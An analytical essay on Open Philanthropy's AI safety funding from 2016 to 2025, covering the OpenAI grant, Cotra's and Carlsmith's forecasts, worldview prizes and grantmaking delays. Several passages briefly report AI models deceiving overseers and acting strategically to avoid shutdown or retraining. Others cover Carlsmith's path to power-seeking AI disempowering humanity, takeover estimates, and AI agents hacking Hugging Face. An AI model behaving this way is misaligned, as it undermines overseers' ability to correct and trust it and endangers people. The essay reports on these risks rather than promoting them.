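In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. This was nearly three times what it had recommended for all AI work in 2016. The grant was for general support, but Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the larger partnership.

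Open Philanthropy wanted to become closely involved with a company or nonprofit that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, such an organisation would probably have far more influence over events than one that worked only on reducing risks. OpenAI also had other large sources of money, so it would not depend too heavily on one funder.

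Both grantee supply and the funder's views help explain the size of this grant. OpenAI had existed only since 2015, and few groups working on AI risk could have taken so much money without becoming dependent on it. The argument for the grant also relied on Karnofsky's forecast, because a funder who expected transformative AI in a hundred years would have had much less reason to want a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017.

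Open Philanthropy disclosed several personal relationships alongside its reasoning. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy said that before the grant it had talked to its technical advisers and several other organisations, including AI labs and safety groups.

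These ties could have biased the decision, but they could also have given Karnofsky better information about OpenAI than other funders had. The disclosure doesn't show how much either effect mattered. In April 2016 Open Philanthropy had already explained why it would not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. A few very successful grants might account for most of the good it did, and Karnofsky thought that excluding his friends' ideas could mean missing some of those grants. To limit bias, staff would tell decision-makers about their relationships, look for opposing views and consult colleagues without such ties.

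In August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees and removed most of its earlier disclosures, which left outsiders with less information to judge this approach. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Investigators still had to report relevant relationships internally, but outsiders cannot tell from the public record how many early AI grants went to people the staff knew personally.

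### How much depended on Karnofsky

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy had designed its process to put "major weight" on the views of individual leaders and programme officers. His change from sceptic to advocate was "a major factor" in its decision to take up AI. He thought this was appropriate, and compared it to an investment firm whose strategy changes when its leaders see the world differently.

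In 2016 each grant recommendation needed sign-off from Karnofsky and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy argued for keeping the number of decision-makers small because a compromise among many people might be sensible but was unlikely to be exceptionally good. In *Projects, People and Processes* (2017), Karnofsky described the ideal as finding staff who would make the decisions he and Tuna would make with more expertise and time. A programme built this way will tend to preserve its leaders' judgments even after they stop examining every grant.

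A disagreement between Berger and Karnofsky in 2014 helps show how much those judgments mattered. Berger's June post, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, ranked AI third, after biosecurity and research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming). He guessed that AI would receive less money than the other two. He was inclined to defer to most AI researchers, who did not seem worried about powerful autonomous systems, although he thought a rigorous public assessment might be worth funding. In a note added to the post, Karnofsky said he found AI substantially more promising. He agreed there were reasons to doubt that early work would help, but thought the stakes justified it even if the chance of success was fairly low.

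Both men were discussing the same investigation, so different evidence probably explains little of the difference between their views. If Berger had been in charge, AI might have become a priority later or received a smaller budget. It probably would have stayed on the list, since even Berger ranked it above most of the other risks. He also wrote before *Superintelligence* came out and before the Puerto Rico conference, and those events might have changed his view too. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called AI "highly important", but still ranked biosecurity first.

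Luke Muehlhauser, who was reviewing past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, had reached his view of the danger differently. He later wrote that since 2010 his inside view had been that if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, it would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. An inside view is what a person's own reasoning suggests before they allow for other people's opinions, and Muehlhauser is more agnostic once he allows for them. He held this inside view before the deep learning results that impressed Karnofsky, so those results can't have produced it. In 2010 Karnofsky still assumed that experts had good reasons not to worry.

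The funders' views explanation therefore fits the 2016 decision well, as long as "views" doesn't mean fixed convictions. Karnofsky started out opposed and changed his mind after one of his own predictions failed. He thought his social circle was a relatively minor influence, which is hard to check because his friends were also his main source of technical information. He wrote that new observations had mostly driven the change, but that he would not necessarily consider someone unreasonable for remaining sceptical after reading his account. The evidence persuaded him, but a reasonable person in his job could have chosen differently.

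### What later success can show

Berger, who had ranked AI third in 2014, told Smith in 2026 that the early AI bets "look quite prescient". Even if he is right, the bets' success is only weak evidence of why Open Philanthropy made them.

Suppose that half of all funders choose causes by weighing evidence, and their choices turn out well 30% of the time, while the other half follow their convictions, and their choices turn out well 15% of the time. If one funder's choice turns out well, the probability that the funder weighed evidence rises from 50% to 67%. One success is some evidence of careful reasoning, but there is still a one in three chance that the funder was following a conviction. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If people with strong convictions also tend to pick causes with decent evidence behind them, the gap between the two success rates shrinks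 and success is even weaker evidence of careful reasoning.

Karnofsky's judgment that AI could soon become enormously important looks much better now than it did to most people in 2016, but that does not show that the first grants made AI safer. Smith's main example of a good investment is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started, but nearly all of the AI money that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2016 went to four other organisations.

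People still disagree about the largest early grant, which went to OpenAI. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* quotes Karnofsky acknowledging that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance. But the grant may not be why OpenAI exists. In a discussion titled *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without Open Philanthropy's money. The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have had to raise money again sooner, or that its other funders would have given more.

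In an earlier period, Karnofsky's approach could also have led a funder to put its senior staff on AI decades too early, even after equally serious conversations with researchers. Muehlhauser's review found at least one period, before the mid-1970s, when researchers greatly overestimated how fast AI would improve. Karnofsky thought there was a substantial chance that he and his colleagues would have believed them.

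## Timeline and risk estimates, and the prizes offered to change funders' minds

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that transformative AI had about an even chance of arriving by 2050. Two years later she changed that date to 2040. She wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that the earlier date should in theory shift money to AI from causes such as biosecurity. But it made no real difference, because Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI than its staff could find and assess grants for.

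This is unusually direct evidence on whether the estimates affected funding. In 2022 grantmaker capacity limited Open Philanthropy's spending on AI, and shorter timelines did not ease that limit, at least until the organisation hired more grantmakers. The estimates still help explain why it wanted to spend more on AI and how far new evidence changed its staff's minds.

### From computing power to a date

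Karnofsky's 2016 forecast relied on a list of research problems that he didn't publish. Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, came with a model that readers could inspect and change. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

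Cotra asked when a developer would be able to afford enough computing power to train such a system. To answer this, she had to estimate how many arithmetic operations the training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she used the human brain, an existing example of general intelligence, as a guide. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out the six ways she counted the computation that went into producing that intelligence, which she called anchors.

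| Anchor | What training has to match | Median or central estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's power, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
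| Medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience a system needs before one can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A system learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a company might wait months. Longer horizons make training more expensive because judging each change takes more computation.

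Cotra gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six anchors were much too low. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. That anchor also implied that existing AI systems had a good chance of being transformative, and they clearly weren't.

She then projected that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She also projected that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

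A simplified example shows how these produce a date. Suppose training takes 3 × 10³⁴ operations, the figure for the medium horizon, and the largest training run in 2025 costs $1 billion. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. By 2025, falling prices and better algorithms would each have multiplied the value of a dollar by four, so the billion-dollar run would be equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations by 2020 standards. The requirement is about 19 million times larger, or 24 doublings. Falling prices and better algorithms each add 0.4 doublings a year, and rising spending adds 0.5, for a total of 1.3. The required run becomes affordable after about 19 years, in 2044, or slightly later because spending reaches its limit just before then.

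Cotra did this for the whole range of requirements. Her model gave about an 8% probability that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

The estimates depended heavily on judgment. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2090 under conservative assumptions and 2040 under aggressive ones, and the probability of it arriving by 2036 ranged from 2% to 45%. She thought the horizon was the largest source of uncertainty. In the simplified example, switching from the short to the long horizon moves the date from about 2037 to 2050 or later.

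### Why Cotra shortened her timelines

By August 2022 Cotra put the probability of transformative AI at about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Two years earlier, her estimate for 2036 had been 15%. Her odds for 2036 had therefore risen about threefold, from 15:85 to 35:65, which means she thought what she had learned was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't.

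Cotra's update lists seven reasons for this, roughly in order of importance. The first four are changes in how she thought about the problem, so not much of it came from watching AI improve. She had imagined that a transformative system would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the faster progress would soon produce systems that could do the rest. Such a system might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more plausible. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to about the size of the brain would be enough, and considered how profits from early AI could pay for faster research.

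Her fifth reason was that deep learning had kept improving as developers used more computing power, although her model already assumed that it would. The sixth was that progress on some benchmarks had been notably faster than forecasters predicted, but she was unsure how much weight to give this. The seventh was that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much useful computation as she had assumed. Correcting this alone makes the date in the simplified example about two and a half years earlier.

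Cotra's estimate responded to evidence, but most of the change came from reconsidering arguments that had been available in 2020. Someone else could have looked at the same two years of progress and revised their estimate less. Cotra acknowledged that her social circle might have influenced her. She constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, although she thought most economists and machine learning researchers would say they were too short. She also had a reason to revise too little, since a large change would make her original estimate look less reasonable.

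### Carlsmith's estimate of the risk

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, addressed how dangerous transformative AI would be, which a date for its arrival doesn't show. He split one route to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
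| People can build, at an affordable cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would but still seem attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems do seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% |
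| The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost almost all its power | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The answer doubles from 5% to 10% if each of the first five probabilities rises by about 15% of its value, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%. Changes this small are hard to justify with evidence, since nobody can measure whether the third probability should be 40% or 46%.

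The format may also push the answer down, because a long chain of conditions tends to produce a small probability, especially if the person estimating a late step doesn't fully imagine that all the earlier ones have happened. A commenter on the Future Fund's prize announcement suggested that optimists tend to ask what must go wrong for disaster to happen, while pessimists ask what must go right to avoid it. A chain of things that must go right would instead produce a small probability of safety. But separating the steps lets critics point to the one they reject.

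### Whether the reports tested Open Philanthropy's view

Open Philanthropy acted on these beliefs before it had written them down properly. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* (2021), Karnofsky said that its longtermist team was making "very large decisions about large amounts of money and talent" based on the hypothesis that this could be the most important century of all time. The main reason for the hypothesis was that AI might cause an explosion of economic growth and scientific progress. He thought it was unhealthy to make such a bet on reasoning that existed mostly in conversations, whiteboard sketches and Google Docs. The team therefore started a project called worldview investigations to write up its most important beliefs in enough detail for sceptics to criticise them.

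The reports therefore elaborated an existing view, at least at first. Cotra's could still have been a test of that view, because it could have produced an unwelcome answer. She chose 2036 as one of her dates to check Karnofsky's 2016 forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by then. Her best guess agreed with the forecast, but her conservative estimate of 2% did not. The result therefore depended on which estimate she judged most plausible, and she worked for the organisation whose forecast she was checking.

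In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she invited feedback from readers of an online forum and warned that her conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". David Roodman, an economist who advised Open Philanthropy, wrote a critical review in April 2020 that is in a public folder of reviews. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* quotes his main objection, to the report's "ecumenical" approach of giving weight to so many different anchors.

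Cotra's largest known error made AI seem less urgent, which is evidence that she did not write the report to justify spending on AI. Her main source on algorithms had found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She used a slower rate because she thought progress towards transformative AI would be harder than progress on a narrow benchmark. In the simplified example, using the measured rate would have moved the date from 2044 to 2039.

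But a cautious estimate might also have come from a wish to seem reasonable to outsiders. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that reviewed the report in 2026, pointed out that none of the changes in Cotra's 2022 update simply increased the rate of algorithmic progress. The commenter could not show that social pressure caused those changes, but the model has so many uncertain inputs that such pressure could easily have influenced its estimate.

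An estimate tests a funding decision better if the funder says beforehand which answers would change the decision. Karnofsky partly did this in 2016, when he said that AI would be a lower priority without his timeline forecast. Carlsmith's risk estimate came with no threshold for changing funding, but the next funder to invite criticism published several.

### The Future Fund's prize

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed its beliefs about AI. Nick Beckstead, who had left Open Philanthropy to run the fund, wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that better answers could prevent the fund from wasting hundreds of millions of dollars. The competition was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that would transform the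 world to a similar extent.

| Claim | Beckstead's estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it leads to extinction or drastically limits humanity's future | 15% | 7% | 35% |

The fund offered $500,000 for any published analysis that moved one of these estimates to a threshold, and more for larger changes. The fund itself would decide whether it had changed its mind. To reassure sceptics, it planned to have a panel of superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events) independently look for entries that deserved a prize but had not won one.

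These targets were demanding but possible. To raise the third estimate from 15% to 35%, an essay would have to triple the odds, which is how far Cotra had moved her estimate for 2036 over two years. The lower threshold, 7%, was closer. Dividing Carlsmith's original 5% by his 65% for the first step gives about 8% for the remaining risk, just above that threshold. The two definitions don't match exactly, but this suggests that an essay might have won by persuading Beckstead of something close to Carlsmith's 2021 numbers. Beckstead thought those numbers were reasonable, though perhaps somewhat low overall.

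The prize covered only some of the beliefs that determine AI's share. A commenter noted that an essay showing another cause to be more important than AI would win nothing. The same commenter thought it would be easier to change the fund's priorities by changing its view of how much good AI work does. If the risk were a tenth of what the fund believed, or the problem cost ten times as much to solve, a dollar spent on AI would be about a tenth as valuable, but only the finding about risk could win a prize. Others complained that contestants couldn't refute reasons that the fund hadn't fully explained.

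The estimates also don't predict the fund's spending very well. Beckstead thought AI was the development most likely to change the course of humanity this century, yet AI had received only about 15% of the fund's money by June 2022. His published timelines were longer than Cotra's, partly because he defined AGI more strictly.

The prize was supposed to stay open until 23 December, but the fund's staff resigned when FTX collapsed in November. Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid, so the fund's promise to change its mind was never tested.

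### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy decided to run a similar contest so that people's work for the first prize would not be wasted. Open Philanthropy (2022) said the new contest would have a smaller prize pool, different judges and different criteria. It opened in March 2023 with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. Entries had to address either the probability that AGI would arrive by 2043 or, if it arrived by 2070, the probability of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it. Judges gave two thirds of the weight to whether an essay changed their beliefs and one third to whether it clarified the ideas involved.

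The judges were anonymous Open Philanthropy employees from its longtermist and global health teams. Their estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe from about 5% to 50% (Open Philanthropy, 2023). With a tenfold difference in the catastrophe estimates, the choice of who set the budget could have made a large difference. In the toy model of a funder dividing money between AI and other risks, making AI work ten times as valuable raises AI's share from 50% to 91%.

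David Thorstad, a philosopher who often criticises longtermist arguments, asked Open Philanthropy to use outside judges. He argued that people who choose to join a group with similar views are especially prone to groupthink, and that a contest they judge themselves will tend to confirm their existing beliefs. Foundations that offer scientific prizes usually appoint mostly outside experts. Open Philanthropy replied that it had considered outside judges but wanted essays that changed its own staff's thinking, which an outsider could not easily assess. It shared the concern about groupthink and admitted that its judges might miss a good point in an essay written in an unfamiliar style.

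Only Open Philanthropy's staff could say what persuaded them, but an argument can be correct without persuading them. Outside judges could have identified good arguments that the staff had dismissed, even if the staff still made the funding decisions.

The contest received 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) named six winners, most of them sceptical of short timelines or high risk. One first prize went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. If investors expected either enormous wealth or human extinction soon, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates should rise. The other went to Quintin Pope, who disputed the use of human evolution as evidence that an AI's abilities could suddenly increase so much that its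 training to behave well would no longer work.

David Wheaton argued that AI was less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default, and Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people was probably safe. Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of an AI takeover using comparisons with past events. Alex Bates examined how uncertainty about the inputs affects estimates of AI risk.

The judges did not endorse all of these arguments. When a reader asked whether Open Philanthropy was now less worried about AI, Schukraft replied that the winning entries had not changed the judges' views very much. The organisation had been looking for the best challenges to its position, so the winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical than its staff. He did not mention any change in grants.

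There is no public sign that the contest changed how money was allocated, even though several winning essays would have supported spending less on AI. The contest may still have helped the judges think more clearly, and good arguments don't have to change a well-considered view.

### What researchers and forecasters expected

People with no role in longtermist funding also shortened their timelines. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than the date from a similar survey the year before (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

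This supports the argument from evidence, because thousands of researchers outside Open Philanthropy's social circle changed their estimates in the same direction as its staff. But the survey answers depended heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation, the 50% date was 2116, although the two questions seem to describe similar achievements.

The researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5% in both years. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded. AI researchers' knowledge of how AI systems work doesn't necessarily make them good at predicting how societies will respond to those systems.

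The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get people with different views to explain them to each other. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, mostly on particular risks. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could win money for persuasive explanations as well as accurate predictions. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and months of discussion did little to close the gap.

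Schukraft called the tournament the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI and awarded the institute a separate $75,000 prize. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research. It was therefore willing to fund people whose results conflicted with its beliefs.

Accepting the superforecasters' numbers would not necessarily have reduced AI's share. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at only 0.01%, while the experts put it at 1%. If funders divided money between the two causes in proportion to the estimated risks, AI would receive 75% on the experts' estimates and 97% on the superforecasters'. This calculation is too simple, because the causes differ in how much money can help and different specialists made the expert estimates for each risk. But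 low estimates of every risk are mainly a reason to spend less on preventing catastrophes overall, and are little help in deciding how to divide the remaining money.

### Forecasts of speed turned out too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin. In March 2025, Todd had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype. His own figures for AI's capabilities by the end of 2026 were still too low.

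The Persuasion Tournament provides similar evidence. On its four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. Coefficient Giving also reports that experts have recently predicted the rate of progress more accurately than superforecasters.

Cotra's model has held up better than the date it predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that she was close on the growth of spending and the falling price of computation. She expected better algorithms to make computation about 30% more productive each year, but the actual rate was about 200%, a tripling. Using the higher rate in the simplified example moves the predicted date from 2044 to 2032. Recalculating a successor to Cotra's model with newer estimates of several inputs gives 2030.

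She had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source had measured progress on an easy task, and later research found that progress is much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements, than on hard tasks at the frontier.

Open Philanthropy's staff were therefore right to take short timelines more seriously than most outsiders did, but in 2020 even they expected AI to arrive later than now seems likely. A funder who followed the superforecasters in 2022 would have had less reason to hurry. This is good support for the view that evidence justified more attention to AI, though most of that evidence arrived after Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority.

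### Nobody can score the forecasts of catastrophe

A forecaster who misjudged how soon transformative AI would arrive could still be right about how dangerous it is. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100, and a 0.76% chance that it would cause extinction if it arrived. The overall estimate is 0.38%, the same as the median in the tournament. If the forecaster then becomes certain that transformative AI will arrive by 2100, the estimate doubles to 0.76%, which is still about a quarter of the experts' 3%. Most of the disagreement in this example is about what happens after the technology arrives.

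If AI arrives sooner, researchers and governments have less time to prepare, which might also raise the chance of catastrophe. How much it rises depends on how hard AI is to control and how well people respond, and benchmark scores measure neither.

A catastrophe would settle some of these forecasts, but a few more years without one would not show whether the right estimate was 0.38% or 3%, because both forecasters would expect to survive those years. Evidence about how AI models behave is more useful. For example, tests in which models deceive their overseers bear on Wheaton's argument that deception is unlikely by default. But someone still has to decide how far the results apply to more capable models, and the judges in Open Philanthropy's contest differed tenfold on the size of the danger after years of access to the same research.

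## Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety spending, 2022 to 2026

Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, even though surveyed AI researchers' estimate of when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Spending roughly doubled by 2024, mostly because of one programme, and then more than tripled in 2025. This spending covers research on how AI models behave, how to test them and how to keep them under control, but not policy work or the courses that bring people into the field.

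| Year | Technical AI safety grants |
|---|---|
| 2022 | about $25M |
| 2023 | about $25M by October |
| 2024 | $46M |
| 2025 | $157M |

Cotra estimated the figures for 2022 and 2023 in a hiring post, *New roles on my team* (2023). The later figures come from Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, though a year earlier Berger had put 2024 spending at roughly $50 million. The funder's totals for 2026 combine technical research with security and fieldbuilding.

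If evidence had set the budget directly, the large increase in spending should have come in 2023 or 2024, not 2025. Something else delayed it, and people at Open Philanthropy described the obstacles at the time.

### A programme without a leader

In early 2021 Open Philanthropy had a technical safety team of three, led by Nick Beckstead, with part-time help from Asya Bergal. All three members left for other jobs that year. Karnofsky then handled the larger grants, such as those to Redwood Research, and Bergal handled the smaller ones. Later he moved to other work, and she moved to the team that funds training and recruitment.

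Nobody was in charge of the portfolio when Cotra began making grants in late 2022. She had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2016 but had not made a grant before then. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited emergency applications from people the FTX Foundation had promised money. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks.

The departures are a fairly good test of how much staff matter, because they probably had little to do with doubts about AI. Beckstead, for example, left to run the FTX Future Fund and still regarded AI as exceptionally important. If staff time had been a hard limit, spending should have fallen after the team left. But Cotra wrote that the $25 million for 2022 was considerably more than Open Philanthropy had given in any of the previous several years, when more people worked on the programme.

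Grants vary widely in size and in how long they take to assess, which probably explains much of how a small staff could move a lot of money. Karnofsky could approve a large grant to a group he already knew, and the FTX emergency forced Cotra to decide quickly. A small staff can work this way for a while, but it will have less time to look for new grantees or work out which research matters most.

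Money was also tighter for a few months, and Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments in November 2022. The following January, in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) repeated his reasons for raising the standard for grants: Open Philanthropy had more funding opportunities to choose between, and Meta's share price had fallen. The pause covered biosecurity too, so it is a poor explanation for any change in AI's share. It had also ended well before 2024, and Berger did not list a shortage of money among his key reasons for the slow spending that year.

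### Depth before volume

Cotra took over the portfolio in 2023. She recalled that most technical grants between 2015 and 2022 had depended on whether a good researcher cared about AI safety. She wanted instead to know how each line of research would help prevent an AI takeover, and to be able to defend her answer to sceptics. For example, if someone pointed out that interpretability (research on what happens inside a model) had achieved little in four years, she wanted to be able to say more than that a funder should support a range of things.

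Developing such views takes months of reading and conversation, and little money goes out in the meantime. The funder may also still be uncertain afterward and decide to fund a range of approaches anyway. Cotra acknowledged both objections, but she thought the preparation improved her decisions and helped her work with researchers to improve their ideas.

Cotra compromised by assessing renewals and familiar applicants fairly quickly and putting most of her effort into one request for proposals, a public call for grant applications on a set topic. The topic was harder and more realistic tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The request led to $25 million in grants, and a broader companion request led to another $2–3 million. Cotra was pleased with the results, but she said a sceptic could argue that less effort per grant would have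 let her fund twice as much across ten areas.

Those tests account for $25 million of the 2024 total of $46 million, leaving $21 million for all other technical research, slightly less than the whole programme received in 2022. Apart from one request for proposals, Open Philanthropy's technical safety spending did not grow in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

Forum user 22tom's *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) totals the AI grants in the public grants database, excluding those for policy or for testing models, at $62 million in 2022, $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024. The 2024 figure is too low because the database was missing grants. The 2022 figure probably includes fieldbuilding and other work, since it is more than twice Cotra's estimate. The actual fall was therefore much smaller than these totals imply, but the database shows no sign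 of growth.

Cotra had less support than she had hoped for. Karnofsky, her manager, left around the time she started making grants, and the remaining leaders knew less about AI. She wrote a long memo defending her approach and wanted them to debate it with her, but they let her go ahead despite being somewhat sceptical. She also found it hard to hire people for a plan she had not fully worked out. Several colleagues worked part-time on the request for agent tests, and she thought she might have got through the grants faster alone.

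Cotra's case complicates the claim that funders' views drove spending, because it shows that a grantmaker's worry about AI isn't enough to predict how much they will spend on it. She was one of the best-known proponents of short timelines and controlled the portfolio, but the money went out slowly. Although her belief that AI was urgent pushed her to spend more, her beliefs about what makes a good grant pushed her to spend less.

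### Why Berger thought the spending was too slow

In Open Philanthropy's review of 2024, Berger wrote that the organisation had spent too slowly on technical safety and was now "playing catchup". He said it had not made the work a higher priority mainly because it had difficulty making qualified senior hires and was disappointed with the results of earlier technical grants. On the second reason, he thought Open Philanthropy had been too slow to recognise how progress in AI was changing what technical research could achieve.

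Cotra decided during 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI capabilities and planning for transformative AI within a few years. Open Philanthropy tried to replace her with a senior outsider who had extensive technical safety experience, but did not find one. Peter Favaloro took over in late 2024 and built a new team.

Open Philanthropy did struggle to fill the position, but it could evidently hire, since its total staff grew from just over 100 to nearly 150 during 2024. People who understood technical safety research and could also judge grants may have been unusually scarce, especially as AI companies wanted many of the same people. But Open Philanthropy might also have found someone sooner if the position had mattered more to its leaders. Berger described a similar gap in information security, which includes preventing the theft of AI models. Open Philanthropy had recognised the importance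 of this work early, but nobody there had clearly been responsible for it in recent years.

Disappointing past results were evidence for spending less. In the toy model of a funder dividing its budget, the number a stands for how much good AI spending does, which depends on how large the danger is and how much each dollar reduces it. If the danger doubles but each dollar turns out to be half as effective at reducing it, a stays the same and so does AI's share. News that AI was advancing quickly therefore didn't have to raise spending on safety research, at least while that research seemed to be making no progress.

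More capable models made better experiments possible. A researcher who wants to know whether an AI system will resist being shut down learns little from a model that can't form a plan. By 2024 there was suggestive evidence that models acted strategically to avoid being turned off or retrained, so researchers could test predictions that had been theoretical and try out countermeasures. Berger admitted that the evidence had already changed and Open Philanthropy had not yet updated its view of it.

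He was writing with hindsight, but others had said similar things earlier. In October 2023 Cotra wrote that technical safety giving was far below where it should be and could "pretty readily double or more" with more staff. Favaloro, while building the new team, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the programme back for a year or two. He added that when the team tried to find out what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

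Both were recruiting, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage of staff. Favaloro's remark about the lack of good projects is more persuasive because it made his team's jobs sound less important.

### How fast the field was growing

The number of AI safety organisations grew quickly during the years when Open Philanthropy's spending did not. An outside count from September 2025 lists 70 groups that do technical work, more than half of which started between 2022 and 2024. By the same count, the number of people working on technical safety rose from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, while the number in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from about 100 to 500.

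These numbers are rough. The list includes companies and government bodies that don't depend on grants, and it counts one organisation twice. It leaves out groups in China and many academics who work on safety without belonging to a group with that label. Many of the new organisations had only a few staff and could not have used tens of millions of dollars. Still, the supply of possible grantees very likely grew before 2025.

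Another funder was finding projects to support. JueYan Zhang, a former investment manager, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to fill urgent gaps, and by 2026 it had raised about $30 million, according to Manifund. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving said it was glad the fund had been active before Coefficient expanded its own technical safety work. This is some evidence that good projects were available during the delay. But $30 million over three years is a small amount and doesn't show that Open Philanthropy could have spent $150 million well in 2023.

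### The 2025 request for proposals

In February 2025 Favaloro's team invited applications in 21 areas of technical research, starting with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy called the request "partly an experiment to understand the demand for funding". It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough, according to its *A Call for AI Safety Research*.

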